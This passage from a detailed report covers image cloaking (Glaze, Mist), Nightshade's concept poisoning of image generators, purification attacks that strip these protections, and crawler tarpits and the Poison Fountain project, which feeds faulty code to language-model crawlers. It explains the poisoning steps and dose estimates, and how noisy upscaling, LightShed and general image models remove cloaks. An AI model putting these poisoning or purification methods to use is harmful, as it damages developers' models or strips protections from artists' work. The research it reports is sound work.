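| Mist, default | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| Mist, high | 8.9% | 49.3% |

At its default setting, Glaze lowered the similarity rating by only 7 points, compared with 41 for Mist. This is much weaker than the success rate of over 90% in the Chicago tests, although the two scales measure different things. Most artists in the Chicago survey were happy to post cloaked pictures, but most people in this study rejected default Glaze, usually because it protected too little. They preferred Mist, even though its marks are easier to see.

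The experiment covers one artist with a consistent digital style, and Januseva and Zarina suspect that Glaze works less well on simple illustrations than on painterly art. Even the imitations based on unprotected pictures scored only 58%, so their model didn't imitate the style very well. They also didn't try to remove the perturbations, so Mist's lead applies only when a mimic trains on the pictures as they are. Still, an illustrator with a similar style has good reason to avoid Glaze's default setting.

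The study also supports the Chicago team's decision to rely on human judges. The image model CLIP rated imitations of unprotected art 95.8% similar to the originals, and imitations of art protected with Glaze's default settings 95.4% similar. Imitations of art protected with Mist's default settings still scored 88.9%, although people thought they looked very different from the originals.

### How Nightshade changes the meaning of a word

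Glaze is designed to counter mimics who fine-tune a model on one artist's work. According to the University of Chicago's page about the tool, it does little for a style the base model already knows. Glaze also puts no pressure on companies that collect billions of pictures to train base models. The university's lab designed Nightshade to apply that pressure. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) explain in *Nightshade* how it spoils a concept, such as a kind of object or an art style, for everyone who uses the affected model.

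To make the model draw cats when someone asks for dogs, the program works as follows:

1. It takes "dog" as the concept to spoil and "cat" as the target.
2. It collects captioned pictures that are typical of dogs. A text encoder ranks the captions by how close they are to the concept, and the program picks at random from the best matches, so that a model trainer can't easily predict which ones it will use.
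3. It asks an image generator for plain pictures of cats.
4. It perturbs each dog picture so that its features approach those of one of the cat pictures, within a limit on visible change.

Nightshade's calculation is nearly the same as Glaze's, but it uses the generated cat in place of the redrawn artwork and a perturbation budget of 0.07 instead of 0.05. The caption still describes the picture correctly, so a person who checks the training data sees a dog labelled as a dog. But the encoder's output resembles a cat, so the model learns to associate the word "dog" with cat-like features.

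A cruder method is to put the caption "dog" on ordinary cat photographs. This also works, but it takes more pictures, and people and filtering software can spot the mismatch. Real cat photographs differ in breed, pose and background, so training on them changes the model in many ways besides the intended one. Pictures from an image generator are closer to how it typically represents a cat, so the poisoned images reinforce one another.

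### Why a few images might be enough

Earlier research on poisoning suggested that poisoned images might have to make up nearly 20% of a training set, or about 120 million images in a set of 600 million. Shan and colleagues' main argument is that an image generator learns what "dog" means mainly from pictures with captions about dogs, so the effect of the poison depends on how many of those pictures there are and hardly at all on the millions of others.

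The Nightshade paper reports how often concepts appear in LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million captioned images. More than 92% of the concepts are each named in less than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 images. The numbers are higher, sometimes much higher, if they include captions that express a similar idea in other words. For example, "portrait" appears in 0.17% of captions, but 3.28% of the images are related to it.

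The researchers tested the argument on four models. They trained one from scratch on a million images. The others were existing models: Stable Diffusion 2, its larger successor SDXL, and DeepFloyd. They trained these three further on 100,000 more images (an appendix gives 50,000), plus the poisoned ones. They attacked 121 concepts, of which 91 were everyday objects and 30 were art styles. An attack succeeded when CLIP identified something other than the requested concept in the generated picture, which happened less than 8% of the time with clean models.

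With 100 poisoned images, Nightshade made SDXL fail on 85% of requests for the poisoned concept. The crude method of using wrong captions needed about 750 images to do as well on the three pretrained models. Nightshade's success rate also stayed above 70% when the researchers computed the poison on one of the four models and used it to train another.

Poisoning one concept also impaired the model on related concepts. The researchers grouped 2,000 concepts by how far their text embeddings were from the poisoned concept's, then measured how often SDXL failed on each group.

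| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned images | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Poison aimed at "dog" therefore also affects "puppy" and "wolf", while most of the model's vocabulary still works. The failure rate of 5% or 6% for distant concepts is no higher than a clean model's normal error rate. The spread helps tool users because a model trainer can't avoid the damage just by blocking the poisoned word.

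Poisoning 250 concepts at once did more general harm. On automatic scores, SDXL's pictures became about as poor as those of an image generator from 2017, even for prompts that nobody had targeted. At 100 poisoned images per concept, such an attack would take 25,000, or a fifth of all the images in an update with 100,000 clean ones. So a small number of images can spoil one concept, but damaging the whole model takes a share close to the old estimate of 20%.

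### The dose for a rare and a common concept

In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed for a successful attack rose in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept. It was about 2% of the clean images. An average concept had 2,260 of these, so roughly 45 poisoned images were enough. The dose for a larger training set is then:

dose = 0.02 × related share × size of the training set

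The table applies this to three of the paper's concepts and a set of 600 million images.

| Concept | Share of images related to it | Related images | Poisoned images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19,680,000 | 393,600 |

A few dozen committed artists could produce enough images to poison "alien", but poisoning "portrait" would take almost 400,000 images, though that is less than 0.07% of the whole dataset. The estimate assumes that a rule measured on one million images holds for a dataset 600 times as large, which the team did not test directly.

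The SDXL result looks much more favourable to Nightshade. SDXL had finished its original training before it saw any poisoned images, and was then updated on 100,000 new images. If those contained the usual mix of subjects, only about 160 of them related to an average concept in the experiment, so the 100 poisoned images made up more than a third of what the model saw about that concept during the update. In LAION-Aesthetic, where an average concept had about 986,000 related images, 100 poisoned ones would be only 0.01% of that number.

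A company that updates its model with 100 million images would have about 160,000 clean ones for the same concept. To match the experiment's proportion, the tool's users would have to contribute about 100,000 poisoned images. A smaller share might also work, especially if the company trains on the images many times, but the figure of 100 poisoned images applies to a small update and can't be assumed to hold for every image generator.

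### Raising the price of scraping

The lab released Nightshade in January 2024. Its stated goal was "not to break models, but to increase the cost of training" on unlicensed data, until companies find it worthwhile to license pictures from their creators. MediaNama (2024) quotes the researchers as saying that model trainers can ignore opt-out lists without penalty, and that outsiders can't reliably tell who has done so. According to The Week's *Nightshade*, the lab's Ben Zhao compared the tool to putting hot sauce in a packed lunch to stop colleagues stealing it from the office fridge.

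The deterrent can work without ruining a model, because a company may pay for filters or licences just to avoid the risk. It does have to make unlicensed images expensive enough, though. Licensing is the cheaper choice only if

L < s + q·h

where L is the price of a licence per image, s the cost of screening an unlicensed image, q the chance that a poisoned image gets through, and h the average harm it causes. Suppose that one image in 10,000 gets through and each does $50 of damage. The expected harm is then half a cent per image, and even a licence at 10 cents would cost far more unless screening were expensive. Tool users can raise the cost by posting more poisoned pictures. They also gain something if a company simply discards every picture that looks altered, since this gives them the exclusion that an ignored opt-out request did not.

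With Nightshade, individual artists do this work for a shared benefit. It isn't a substitute for Glaze, and the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) advised artists whose style someone might copy not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone. Artists who followed this advice had to use both programs, which took more computing time and changed their pictures more visibly.

### Downloads and effects outside the laboratory

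Nightshade had more than 250,000 downloads in its first five days. Glaze had over 740,000 within about three months of its release in March 2023. Zhao later told the University of Chicago Magazine that Glaze had reached five million downloads in 21 months, and then almost seven million. These are very large numbers for research software, but one person may download several versions, and a download doesn't show that anyone posted a protected picture.

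Januseva and Zarina's survey suggests that regular use is less common. Of the 45 artists, four used Glaze, two used Nightshade, and four used Cara, a social network for artists with Glaze built in. Two thirds did nothing to protect the work they posted. The survey reached mostly young people through a Latvian university and artists' circles, so it doesn't measure use worldwide.

The lab still maintains Glaze, which was at version 2.2 in November 2026. Zhao has also begun to help creators in other ways. *Creators' hero unveils ethical tech venture in fight to preserve human creativity* (Lovelace, 2026) reports that he launched a non-profit called ETCH in April 2026. Its first product identifies music made by AI and doesn't alter anyone's work.

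The strongest evidence that either tool affects a commercial system is the scenario.gg test of Glaze. The researchers supplied all the pictures, but the service trained on them and produced poor imitations. Glaze damaged only the models trained for that test, which is all it is supposed to do.

All of the makers' evidence for Nightshade comes from models they trained or updated themselves, and they report no harm to a model in public use. Their experiments begin with the poison already in the training set. Outside the laboratory, many people first have to post pictures that attack the same concept, a crawler has to collect them, and enough have to survive the company's filters and resizing. If the new model draws cats when asked for dogs, its developers can notice the fault before release and go back to an earlier version. They would still have wasted an expensive training run, which is the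 kind of cost Nightshade is meant to impose, but the public might never hear about it.

In *Artists Are Using Poisoned Pixel Cloaks to Protect Their Art From AI*, Mihai considers it unclear whether poisoning can work on a large scale. A rough calculation with invented usage figures shows the difficulty. Suppose 250,000 people each post ten pictures treated with Nightshade, spread evenly over 1,000 concepts. That makes 2,500 poisoned pictures per concept, which is more than the estimated number needed for "alien" but less than 1% of the estimated number needed for "portrait". If only one in ten ends up in a particular company's training set, 250 remain for each concept, too few for either.

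## 2023–2026: how the protections on artworks were removed

A cloak can protect an artwork only if it is still in the image when someone trains a model on it. In October 2023, seven months after Glaze came out, researchers at three American universities published a method for removing cloaks. Security researchers call this purification. Later methods were simpler and mostly worked better. By 2026, anyone could remove some protections by asking a general-purpose image model to "denoise the image".

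### IMPRESS and the first rebuttal

The 2023 method exploits a side effect of the cloak. Stable Diffusion can compress an ordinary picture into a latent and rebuild it almost unchanged. When Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, did this with a Monet painting that Glaze had cloaked, the rebuilt picture drifted towards the false style, which was Picasso's cubism. Their program therefore looks for a picture that the model can rebuild faithfully and that still looks like the cloaked one. It minimises

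‖x′ − D(E(x′))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x′, x) − p, 0)

Here x is the cloaked artwork, x′ the purified version, E the encoder and D the decoder. The first term is the difference between the purified picture and its rebuilt copy. The second adds a penalty if the visible change exceeds p, as in Glaze. The program does not need the uncloaked original.

Cao and colleagues wrote their own version of Glaze from the published description and fine-tuned models on 24 works per artist. Two automatic classifiers sorted the generated pictures into 39 genres, and an imitation counted as successful if the artist's genre was among the top three guesses. With unaltered training pictures, the two classifiers gave success rates of 91% and 95%. Glaze cut both to about 43%, and IMPRESS raised them back to 87% and 82%. Shrinking the Glaze-protected pictures and enlarging them raised the second classifier's rate to 68%.

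The researchers also tried to strengthen Glaze against their own method. They added the rebuilding error to the quantity that Glaze minimises, so that the model would rebuild cloaked pictures as faithfully as clean ones. Even with the best weighting they found, purification restored the success rate to more than 80%. When they gave the new term a very high weight, the cloak stopped working. The two aims conflict because Glaze works by distorting the encoding of a picture, and the model can't faithfully rebuild a picture from a distorted encoding.

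The Chicago team received the code and ran its own tests. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the team objected that the original experiments focused on famous painters whose styles Stable Diffusion had already learned, whereas Glaze is meant for living artists. When the team tried IMPRESS on works by Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations contained many artefacts, as did those of two historical painters of smooth surfaces, Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin. IMPRESS also blurred pictures that had no cloak. A classifier will label even a terrible cubist painting as cubist, so its score can be high when the imitation is useless.

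The objection to classifiers is sound, but it also weakens some of the early evidence for Glaze, because the Chicago team itself used classifier scores until October 2023. The rest of the rebuttal relies on example pictures from a handful of artists, with no human ratings or success rate. At the end of 2023, there was good reason to doubt both the cloak and the method for removing it.

### Noise, upscaling and human judges

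Hönig and colleagues, from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, designed their study to answer these objections. They chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones who were unlikely to feature much in the base model's training data. They protected the pictures with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, all at their strongest settings, and tried four ways to defeat the protection:

- **Random noise:** they added a little Gaussian noise to each picture.
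- **DiffPure:** they added noise, then had a diffusion model remove it together with the perturbation.
- **Noisy upscaling:** they added noise, then ran the picture through Stable Diffusion's upscaler, a program for enlarging images.
- **IMPRESS++:** they used a modified version of IMPRESS.

The first three methods change only the pictures, so a mimic could use them before uploading the results to a commercial fine-tuning service. The Chicago team had already tested a version of noisy upscaling that used JPEG compression instead of noise, and reported that Glaze withstood it. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler made the compression artefacts worse. It handled random noise much better because its developers had trained it on noisy images.

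To measure success, the researchers generated pairs of pictures for ten prompts per artist. One picture came from a model trained on protected art, with or without purification, and the other from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. Five paid online workers compared each pair, so each artist received 50 votes per combination of tool and method:

success rate = votes for the picture from protected art / 50

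If the two pictures are equally good, people should pick each about half the time. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it nearly always spoiled the imitation. For example, 21 votes out of 50 is a success rate of 42%, close to the 50% expected with no protection. The workers judged style and quality in separate surveys, and the table gives the average for each, with style first.

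| Treatment of the protected art | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% / 22% | 19% / 9% | 22% / 12% |
| Random noise | 35% / 30% | 35% / 21% | 31% / 21% |
| DiffPure | 38% / 32% | 37% / 36% | 31% / 27% |
| IMPRESS++ | 28% / 35% | 32% / 37% | 29% / 32% |
| Noisy upscaling | 42% / 39% | 44% / 43% | 44% / 45% |

Noisy upscaling was the best method in every column, and for the median artist its success rate was about 40% or higher against each tool. It worked about equally well for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%), so the Chicago team's main objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply to noisy upscaling. The table does support the team's doubts about IMPRESS, because even the improved version gave slightly worse style matches against Glaze than no purification did.

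Mist protected artworks better than Glaze when the mimic did nothing to remove the protection, which fits Januseva and Zarina's results with a single artist. Noisy upscaling removed Mist's advantage.

The first row contains the most awkward result for Glaze. When no one tried to get around the cloak, people preferred the style of the picture made from Glazed art to that of the one made from unprotected art in about 30% of comparisons. The Chicago team's own evaluation implied a rate of at most about 10%. In that evaluation, about 6% of imitations succeeded despite Glaze and about 4% failed without it. The 10% limit assumes that a picture made from Glazed art wins only when it is one of those successes or its rival is one of those failures.

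Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to the fine-tuning script. They used a popular ready-made script, while the Chicago team used its own, which it shared with them. The Chicago script produced worse imitations even from unprotected art, perhaps because it used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper reports version 2.1. Part of Glaze's apparent success may therefore have been due to the weak script used to test it, and artists can't control which script a real mimic uses.

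The researchers also report that a mimic who tries all four methods and keeps the best result for each prompt does better than one working from unprotected art, with success rates of 51% to 62%. However, human votes selected the best of four attempts, while the rival had only one. A real mimic can also choose the best result, but this doesn't mean that purified pictures are better training material than clean ones.

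Protection varied widely between styles, and ten artists are too few to show how. Against Glaze, noisy upscaling scored 58% on style for one contemporary artist and 30% for another, whose style the model imitated poorly even from unprotected pictures. The judges were not artists. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit some, but most of those they approached were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in tools that protect artists. A few agreed that the imitations of their own work were successful. Lay judges may miss flaws that a painter would notice, but they resemble the people who buy illustrations, so their opinion matters for an artist's income.

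### Glaze 2.1 and the case for imperfect tools

Hönig and colleagues warned the tools' makers before publishing in June 2024. The Chicago team thanked them and confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on Glaze 1 and some effect on Glaze 2.0, which had come out in the meantime. Hönig and colleagues had tested version 2.0 on one artist, Stas Voloshin, who works in a cartoon style, and found its cloak more visible but no harder to remove.

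The Chicago team quickly released Glaze 2.1 with changes aimed at the new attack. The team explained in its reply that noisy upscaling replaces many of the artist's pixels with a model's guesses, so it destroys detail along with the cloak. The damage is worst for faces, textured art and high contrast. Smooth, flat styles such as anime are the most vulnerable to this attack. The team said IMPRESS, in contrast, struggles with smooth surfaces. A mimic could therefore choose the method that suits the artist's style.

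It is hard to tell how much version 2.1 helped. The team first tested it against its own copy of the attack, then added results from Hönig and colleagues' code, which produced better pictures. The team still considered 2.1 stronger than earlier versions, but supported this only with sample images and gave no success rate. Neither side appears to have published a user study of version 2.1.

The Chicago team shared less of its code than Hönig and colleagues did. It provided its fine-tuning script but was unable to share the code of Glaze itself, so Hönig and colleagues had to use the Windows program without knowing its settings. Keeping the code private may slow down someone who wants to reverse the cloak exactly, but it didn't protect against noisy upscaling, which requires no knowledge of how Glaze works. It also made independent evaluation harder. Publishing the attack risked helping mimics,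 but all the parts of noisy upscaling had been freely available before Glaze came out.

The two teams disagreed more sharply about whether to release such tools at all. The Chicago team took Hönig and colleagues to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and compared Glaze to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful without any guarantee. It wrote that artists understand this is "an ongoing battle" and will cloak their pictures again when an update appears. Hönig and colleagues object, as critics of face cloaks did, that updates can't protect pictures that have already been copied and that misplaced trust may lead people to post more.

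The comparison with virus scanners holds for new pictures but not for old ones. According to VentureBeat, people had downloaded Glaze more than 2.3 million times by March 2024, so a good deal of art probably carries a cloak from before version 2.1. The harm, if any, depends on what the artist would have done without Glaze. Someone who has to post a portfolio to get commissions loses only some computing time and a little picture quality if the cloak fails. But many artists in the Chicago survey had removed work from the web or expected to post less. If they put it back because of Glaze, they took a risk they had meant to avoid.

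### LightShed learns to recognise the poison

Noisy upscaling treats every picture the same way, whether or not it has a cloak. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio, presented a method that first finds the protected pictures. Because anyone can download Glaze and Nightshade, the method uses them to make protected examples and learns what the perturbations look like, much as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did with cloaks on faces.

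In the method Martin and colleagues describe, an autoencoder learns to ignore a picture's content and output only its estimate of the perturbation. The program then calculates the entropy of this estimate, a measure of how much information it contains. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the picture as protected and subtracts the estimated perturbation from it.

LightShed flagged 99.98% of the pictures poisoned with Nightshade and none of the clean ones. By the estimate in the previous section, it takes about 1,440 poisoned pictures to spoil the concept "alien" in a training set of 600 million. At that detection rate, only one poisoned picture in 5,000 would get past the filter, so artists would have to place 7.2 million in the training set, 100 times the number of alien-related pictures in it. Pictures from the web, which people have cropped and compressed, may be harder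 to recognise than those in the test, and a new version of Nightshade might require a retrained detector. But even a filter that missed 1% of poisoned pictures would raise the number needed to 144,000.

Martin and colleagues suggest that Glaze and Nightshade's perturbations are so easy to recognise because they have a regular structure that follows a picture's shapes and dominant directions. Applying one tool after the other made this structure easier to detect. Artists who followed the Chicago lab's advice not to rely on Nightshade alone may therefore have made their work easier for a detector to find.

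LightShed doesn't refute the Chicago lab's case for Nightshade as a deterrent, because a company would still have to build a detector, run it on every picture and keep it up to date. But it suggests that the extra cost could be small. Artists also might not get their pictures excluded, since a company could use LightShed to clean the flagged ones and keep them in the training set.

The researchers who built LightShed say they want to help artists. One of them, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, calls the work "a chance to co-evolve defenses" in a University of Cambridge announcement. The LightShed project page offers the code only for research and only on request by email, which makes misuse a little harder, although the published paper describes the method. The Chicago lab's own pages show no obvious response to LightShed. A University of Chicago list of known attacks on Glaze includes IMPRESS and noisy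 upscaling but not LightShed. The only version 2.2 feature listed on the home page, Glaze Project's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, is support for newer graphics cards.

### Asking a general model to denoise

By February 2026, a mimic no longer needed a special program to remove the protections. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image models with short instructions such as "Denoise the image". They used four openly available models, FLUX and three versions of Stable Diffusion, and OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o. The open models add noise to the picture's latent and then remove it, guided by the prompt. More noise destroys more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

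The researchers tested six kinds of protection, and the results varied widely. The table shows the FLUX results for whichever of eight prompts worked best.

| Protection | Purpose | Measure | Before | After FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | Prevent style mimicry | Imitations with the right style in the top three | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| SIREN | Show that a model trained on someone's pictures | Generated pictures traced to the protected set | 100% | 1.6% |
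| UnGANable | Prevent fake versions of a face | Reconstructed faces that match the real person | 0% | 76% |
| PRC | Mark a picture as AI-made | Watermarks detected | 100% | 26% |
| Tree-Ring | Mark a picture as AI-made | Watermarks detected | 100% | 79% |
| VINE | Add a hidden mark to a finished picture | Watermarks detected | 100% | 88% |

FLUX nearly wiped out SIREN's marks but left most of the Tree-Ring and VINE watermarks in place. VINE was vulnerable to cropping, however, because it puts much of its signal near the edges. After the researchers cropped 0.7% of the picture, a detector found only 6.6% of the VINE watermarks. The paper's title therefore overstates the result for some kinds of watermark, but it is fairly accurate for the protections on art and faces.

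The test did not include Glaze or Nightshade. The evidence on artists' styles comes from pictures protected with Mist, and it has the same weaknesses that the Chicago team pointed out in the IMPRESS paper. The researchers used 19 paintings by Van Gogh, whose style Stable Diffusion could already imitate, and used the image model CLIP to classify the imitations. CLIP ranked Van Gogh's style first for only 4.1% of them, so the figure of 74.6% depends heavily on counting second and third places. FLUX did beat INSIGHT, a specialised method that uses a photograph of a protected picture to purify it. INSIGHT reached 48.2% on the same paintings.

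A small user study compared general models with LightShed and noisy upscaling, using photographs of cats instead of artworks. The researchers protected the photographs with Mist, purified them with each method, taught a model the concept from groups of five, and asked people to compare the new cat images it produced. Participants strongly preferred the results from GPT-4o to those from either specialised method, and in more than 80% of comparisons they found them more fitting than the results from unprotected photographs. They preferred the results from unprotected photographs to LightShed's more than 85% of the time.

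Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist. They may be right, but their study can't show it clearly. They found no significant difference in quality between cats from clean photographs and cats from photographs with Mist still in place, so LightShed had little measurable damage to repair. LightShed may itself have damaged the photographs. The study also had only 21 participants.

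GPT-4o removes protections well, but it tends to redraw a picture instead of only cleaning it, which is a drawback for someone copying an artist's style. In the watermark test, it redrew a white tiger as a slightly different one. Such changes don't matter if the goal is a convincing picture of a cat, but an illustrator's style may lie in the small details that the model changes. However, newer and larger models generally removed more protection in these tests, and image models have improved since GPT-4o.

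Specialised methods are also still improving. *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts a picture's latent until it decodes to the right image and the denoiser can process it easily. The paper tests this on photographs of faces, cats and sheep. Anti-DreamBooth reduced the average similarity between a generated face and the real person from 0.465 to 0.256, and the new method raised it back to 0.452. But adding plain random noise to the photographs raised it to 0.436. A mimic who wants a fake portrait may therefore need only a basic photo editor, although noise alone worked much less well on the artworks in Hönig and colleagues' study.

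### Stronger protections and forecasts for each artwork

A perturbation can be designed with the purifier in mind, and Pleimling and colleagues tried this with two of the protections. For UnGANable, they ran a denoiser after every step of the calculation so that the next step could compensate for the damage. They tested this on 17 pictures whose protection the denoiser had previously defeated, and the new protection survived on only about three. The same approach failed completely with SIREN. In both cases, the calculation stopped making progress once it included the denoiser. UnGANable protects faces and SIREN is for tracing, so neither is a cloak for art, but Cao and colleagues had run into much the same problem with Glaze.

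*StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) reduces the computation needed to make the perturbation by working on only part of the model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 layers that connect the words of a prompt to parts of the picture, and the paper reports that the middle layers respond more strongly to an artist's name than to a word such as "dog". The tool trains only the four layers with the largest difference to learn the artist's style, and keeps adjusting the perturbation to make that training fail.

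The most thorough test of the newer protections, *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park et al., November 2026), applied six methods, including StyleProtect, to 300 artworks at nine strengths each. The researchers fine-tuned a model on each protected artwork and calculated a protection score. A score of 0 means the model imitated the artwork as well as it would have without protection, and 1 means it did no better than a model that had never seen the artwork.

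The same method at the same strength gave very different results for different artworks, and works that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others. An individual artist can therefore learn very little from an average success rate. Kang and colleagues built a program called PATINA that makes predictions for each picture. It measures properties such as texture and colour, runs a short trial protection, and predicts the score for all 54 combinations of method and strength. It then recommends the weakest combination that should be enough. This takes about a quarter of the computation needed to fine-tune a model once.

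Five people set the threshold for sufficient protection at the score where about half of the imitations had lost the style or become too distorted to use. When all artworks were protected with the same setting, 17.8% fell short of this threshold on one of the style measures. PATINA reduced the share to 3.8% with equally visible changes to the artworks. Among the quarter of artworks that were hardest to protect, the share fell from 48.4% to 3.0%.

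Purification undid much of this gain. After JPEG compression, 82.4% of the artworks still reached the required level of protection with PATINA, compared with 79.0% with a single setting. After noisy upscaling, the best single method protected only 54% of the artworks, even at the highest strength. PATINA can, however, warn the artist beforehand that an artwork may not stay protected.

| Forecast for noisy upscaling | Share of artworks | Actually protected at the highest strength |
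|---|---|---|
| Warning that no method will be enough | 48% | 33% |
| No warning | 52% | 74% |

These warnings are useful but far from reliable, since about a quarter of the artworks without one still failed. The required level is also low for an artist who wants to stop a determined mimic. If half of all imitations are unusable, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is only about one in a thousand. Kang and colleagues also used automatic scores, which earlier studies found unreliable for style. Still, the result shows that some artworks can withstand noisy upscaling if the artist accepts a strong perturbation, and a forecast could help an artist decide which pictures to keep offline.

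### What image developers are known to do

All of these attacks took place in research laboratories. They show what a mimic or a company could do with protected art, but they are not evidence that anyone does it.

No major image developer appears to have disclosed whether it searches its training data for cloaked pictures, discards them or purifies them. Nicholas Carlini, a member of Hönig and colleagues' team, worked at Google DeepMind, so at least one company had staff who knew the techniques well, but this is not evidence of how Google prepares its training data. Similarly, GPT-4o's success against Mist shows that a customer can use an OpenAI product to clean pictures, but not whether OpenAI does so itself.

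OpenAI has publicly responded to complaints about style by restricting some prompts. In March 2025, a new image model in ChatGPT set off a wave of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The University of Cambridge announcement reports that OpenAI then introduced safeguards to block some requests for the styles of living artists. LightShed points out that these safeguards don't keep an artist's pictures out of the training data and can't stop anyone from fine-tuning an openly available model at home.

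Developers may also weaken the perturbations without meaning to. They usually resize pictures before training, and many websites compress uploads. In Cao and colleagues' tests, heavy resizing or heavy compression alone undid about half of the damage that Glaze had done to the imitations. If a company's model seems unaffected by cloaked art, routine processing could be the reason.

Deliberate purification would be easy for a mimic with 20 pictures but harder for a company with hundreds of millions. If each picture took five seconds on one graphics card, 600 million pictures would take about 95 years, or five weeks on 1,000 cards. A large developer could afford that but would have little reason to pay for it unless cloaked pictures were common enough to do harm. It would make more sense to run a fast detector first and purify or discard only the pictures it flags.

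Copyright law may give companies another reason to discard cloaked pictures. In their reply to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues say that purification may violate Section 1201 of US copyright law, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to protected works. They also suggest that a cloak probably counts as an explicit refusal to let others train on the picture. The difficulty with the first argument is that a cloak doesn't stop anyone from opening the picture. The second looks stronger now that detectors such as LightShed exist, because a company that can detect a cloak would find it harder to claim that it missed the refusal.

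Outsiders can't inspect a company's training data, but they can test services that fine-tune models for customers. In 2023 the Chicago team uploaded Glazed art to one such service, scenario.gg, and got poor imitations back. Repeating that experiment on current services, with cloaked and uncloaked works by the same artists, would show whether the cloaks still have an effect there. If a service resisted the cloaks, the experiment would not show whether it purified its customers' pictures or used a better model.

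## 2024–2026: poisoned text and music for AI crawlers

Language models learn mostly from text that crawlers copy from the web. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should leave alone, but nothing forces companies to obey it. According to 404 Media, AI companies use many crawlers whose names often change, and some companies ignore the file or find ways around it. Since the start of 2025, programmers have released tools that waste the time of unwelcome crawlers, and others have tried to damage the models. Musicians and engineers have tried similar things with sound.

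### Mazes for crawlers

An anonymous programmer who goes by Aaron released Nepenthes, named after a carnivorous plant, in January 2025. He began planning it after Facebook's crawler made more than 30 million requests to his site, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. Nepenthes is a tarpit, a program that traps automated visitors. It slowly serves an endless series of generated pages, each full of links to more of them. Aaron describes it as "an infinite maze holding a minotaur", with the crawler as the minotaur, according to PC Gamer. He warns users that the program is deliberately malicious.

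The text on the pages comes from a Markov chain, a very simple language model. The program counts which words follow which in some real text, then picks each new word in proportion to those counts:

P(next word is w, given current word v) = count of "v w" / count of v

In the text "the cat sat on the mat and the cat slept", "the" comes before "cat" twice and before "mat" once, so the program follows "the" with "cat" two-thirds of the time. It might write "the mat and the cat sat on the cat slept", which is nonsense even though every pair of neighbouring words is normal.

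Iocaine, also from January 2025, sends crawlers into the maze directly. It works behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives all of a site's visitors and sends suspected AI crawlers to generated pages and everyone else to the real site. According to its documentation, iocaine only generates garbage and leaves any slowing of crawlers to the proxy. In March 2025 the internet company Cloudflare introduced its own maze, with pages written by AI. *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Cloudflare's estimate that AI crawlers send its network more than 50 billion requests a day, nearly 1% of its traffic.

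Mazes trap a crawler that has no built-in limit. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a crawler on a copy of the Iocaine maze and on an ordinary site with similar pages. It finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 requests.

Dan Silvers ran a much larger test with real AI crawlers. He built a website for a fictitious company, with billions of possible pages that the server generates on request, and did nothing to slow or block visitors. The site answered a billion requests in five months. The table gives some of the totals from *Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026), his talk to an internet standards meeting in Vienna.

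| Crawler | Requests | Requests for robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 247.6 million | 91 |
| OpenAI (GPTBot) | 150.7 million | 5 |
| Tencent | 97.1 million | 836 |
| Anthropic (ClaudeBot) | 63.1 million | 244,916 |
| Amazon | 41.6 million | 137 |
| Meta (ExternalAgent) | 32.6 million | 1 |

A low number in the last column doesn't prove that a company ignored the file, because one crawler can fetch it for another. OpenAI's search crawler, for example, requested it 194,888 times. The totals do show that large companies will copy a lot of worthless text. Silvers also found that Alibaba's crawler posed as a visitor arriving from Google in Chrome on an Android phone, so a tool like Iocaine that recognised crawlers by name would have sent it to the real site.

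This probably cost the companies little. Aaron invited site owners to let crawlers download as much rubbish as they had disk space to store. One page in Silvers's log was about 23 kilobytes, and if that was typical, all 150 million of GPTBot's pages would fit on a single four-terabyte hard drive. Silvers needed donated computers and network capacity to serve them. Many site owners prefer to block AI crawlers instead, and Zhang and colleagues note that more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to do so by July 2025.

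### Faulty code from Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain became public in early January 2026. Its anonymous makers instead want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems," as they write on its website, because they consider such systems a threat to humanity. One of them told The Register that the members work for major US AI companies, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026).

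To take part, a site owner configures the server to forward crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, which returns newly generated code or text that looks normal but contains mistakes. This content reaches the crawler through the owner's site, so it looks like part of that site.

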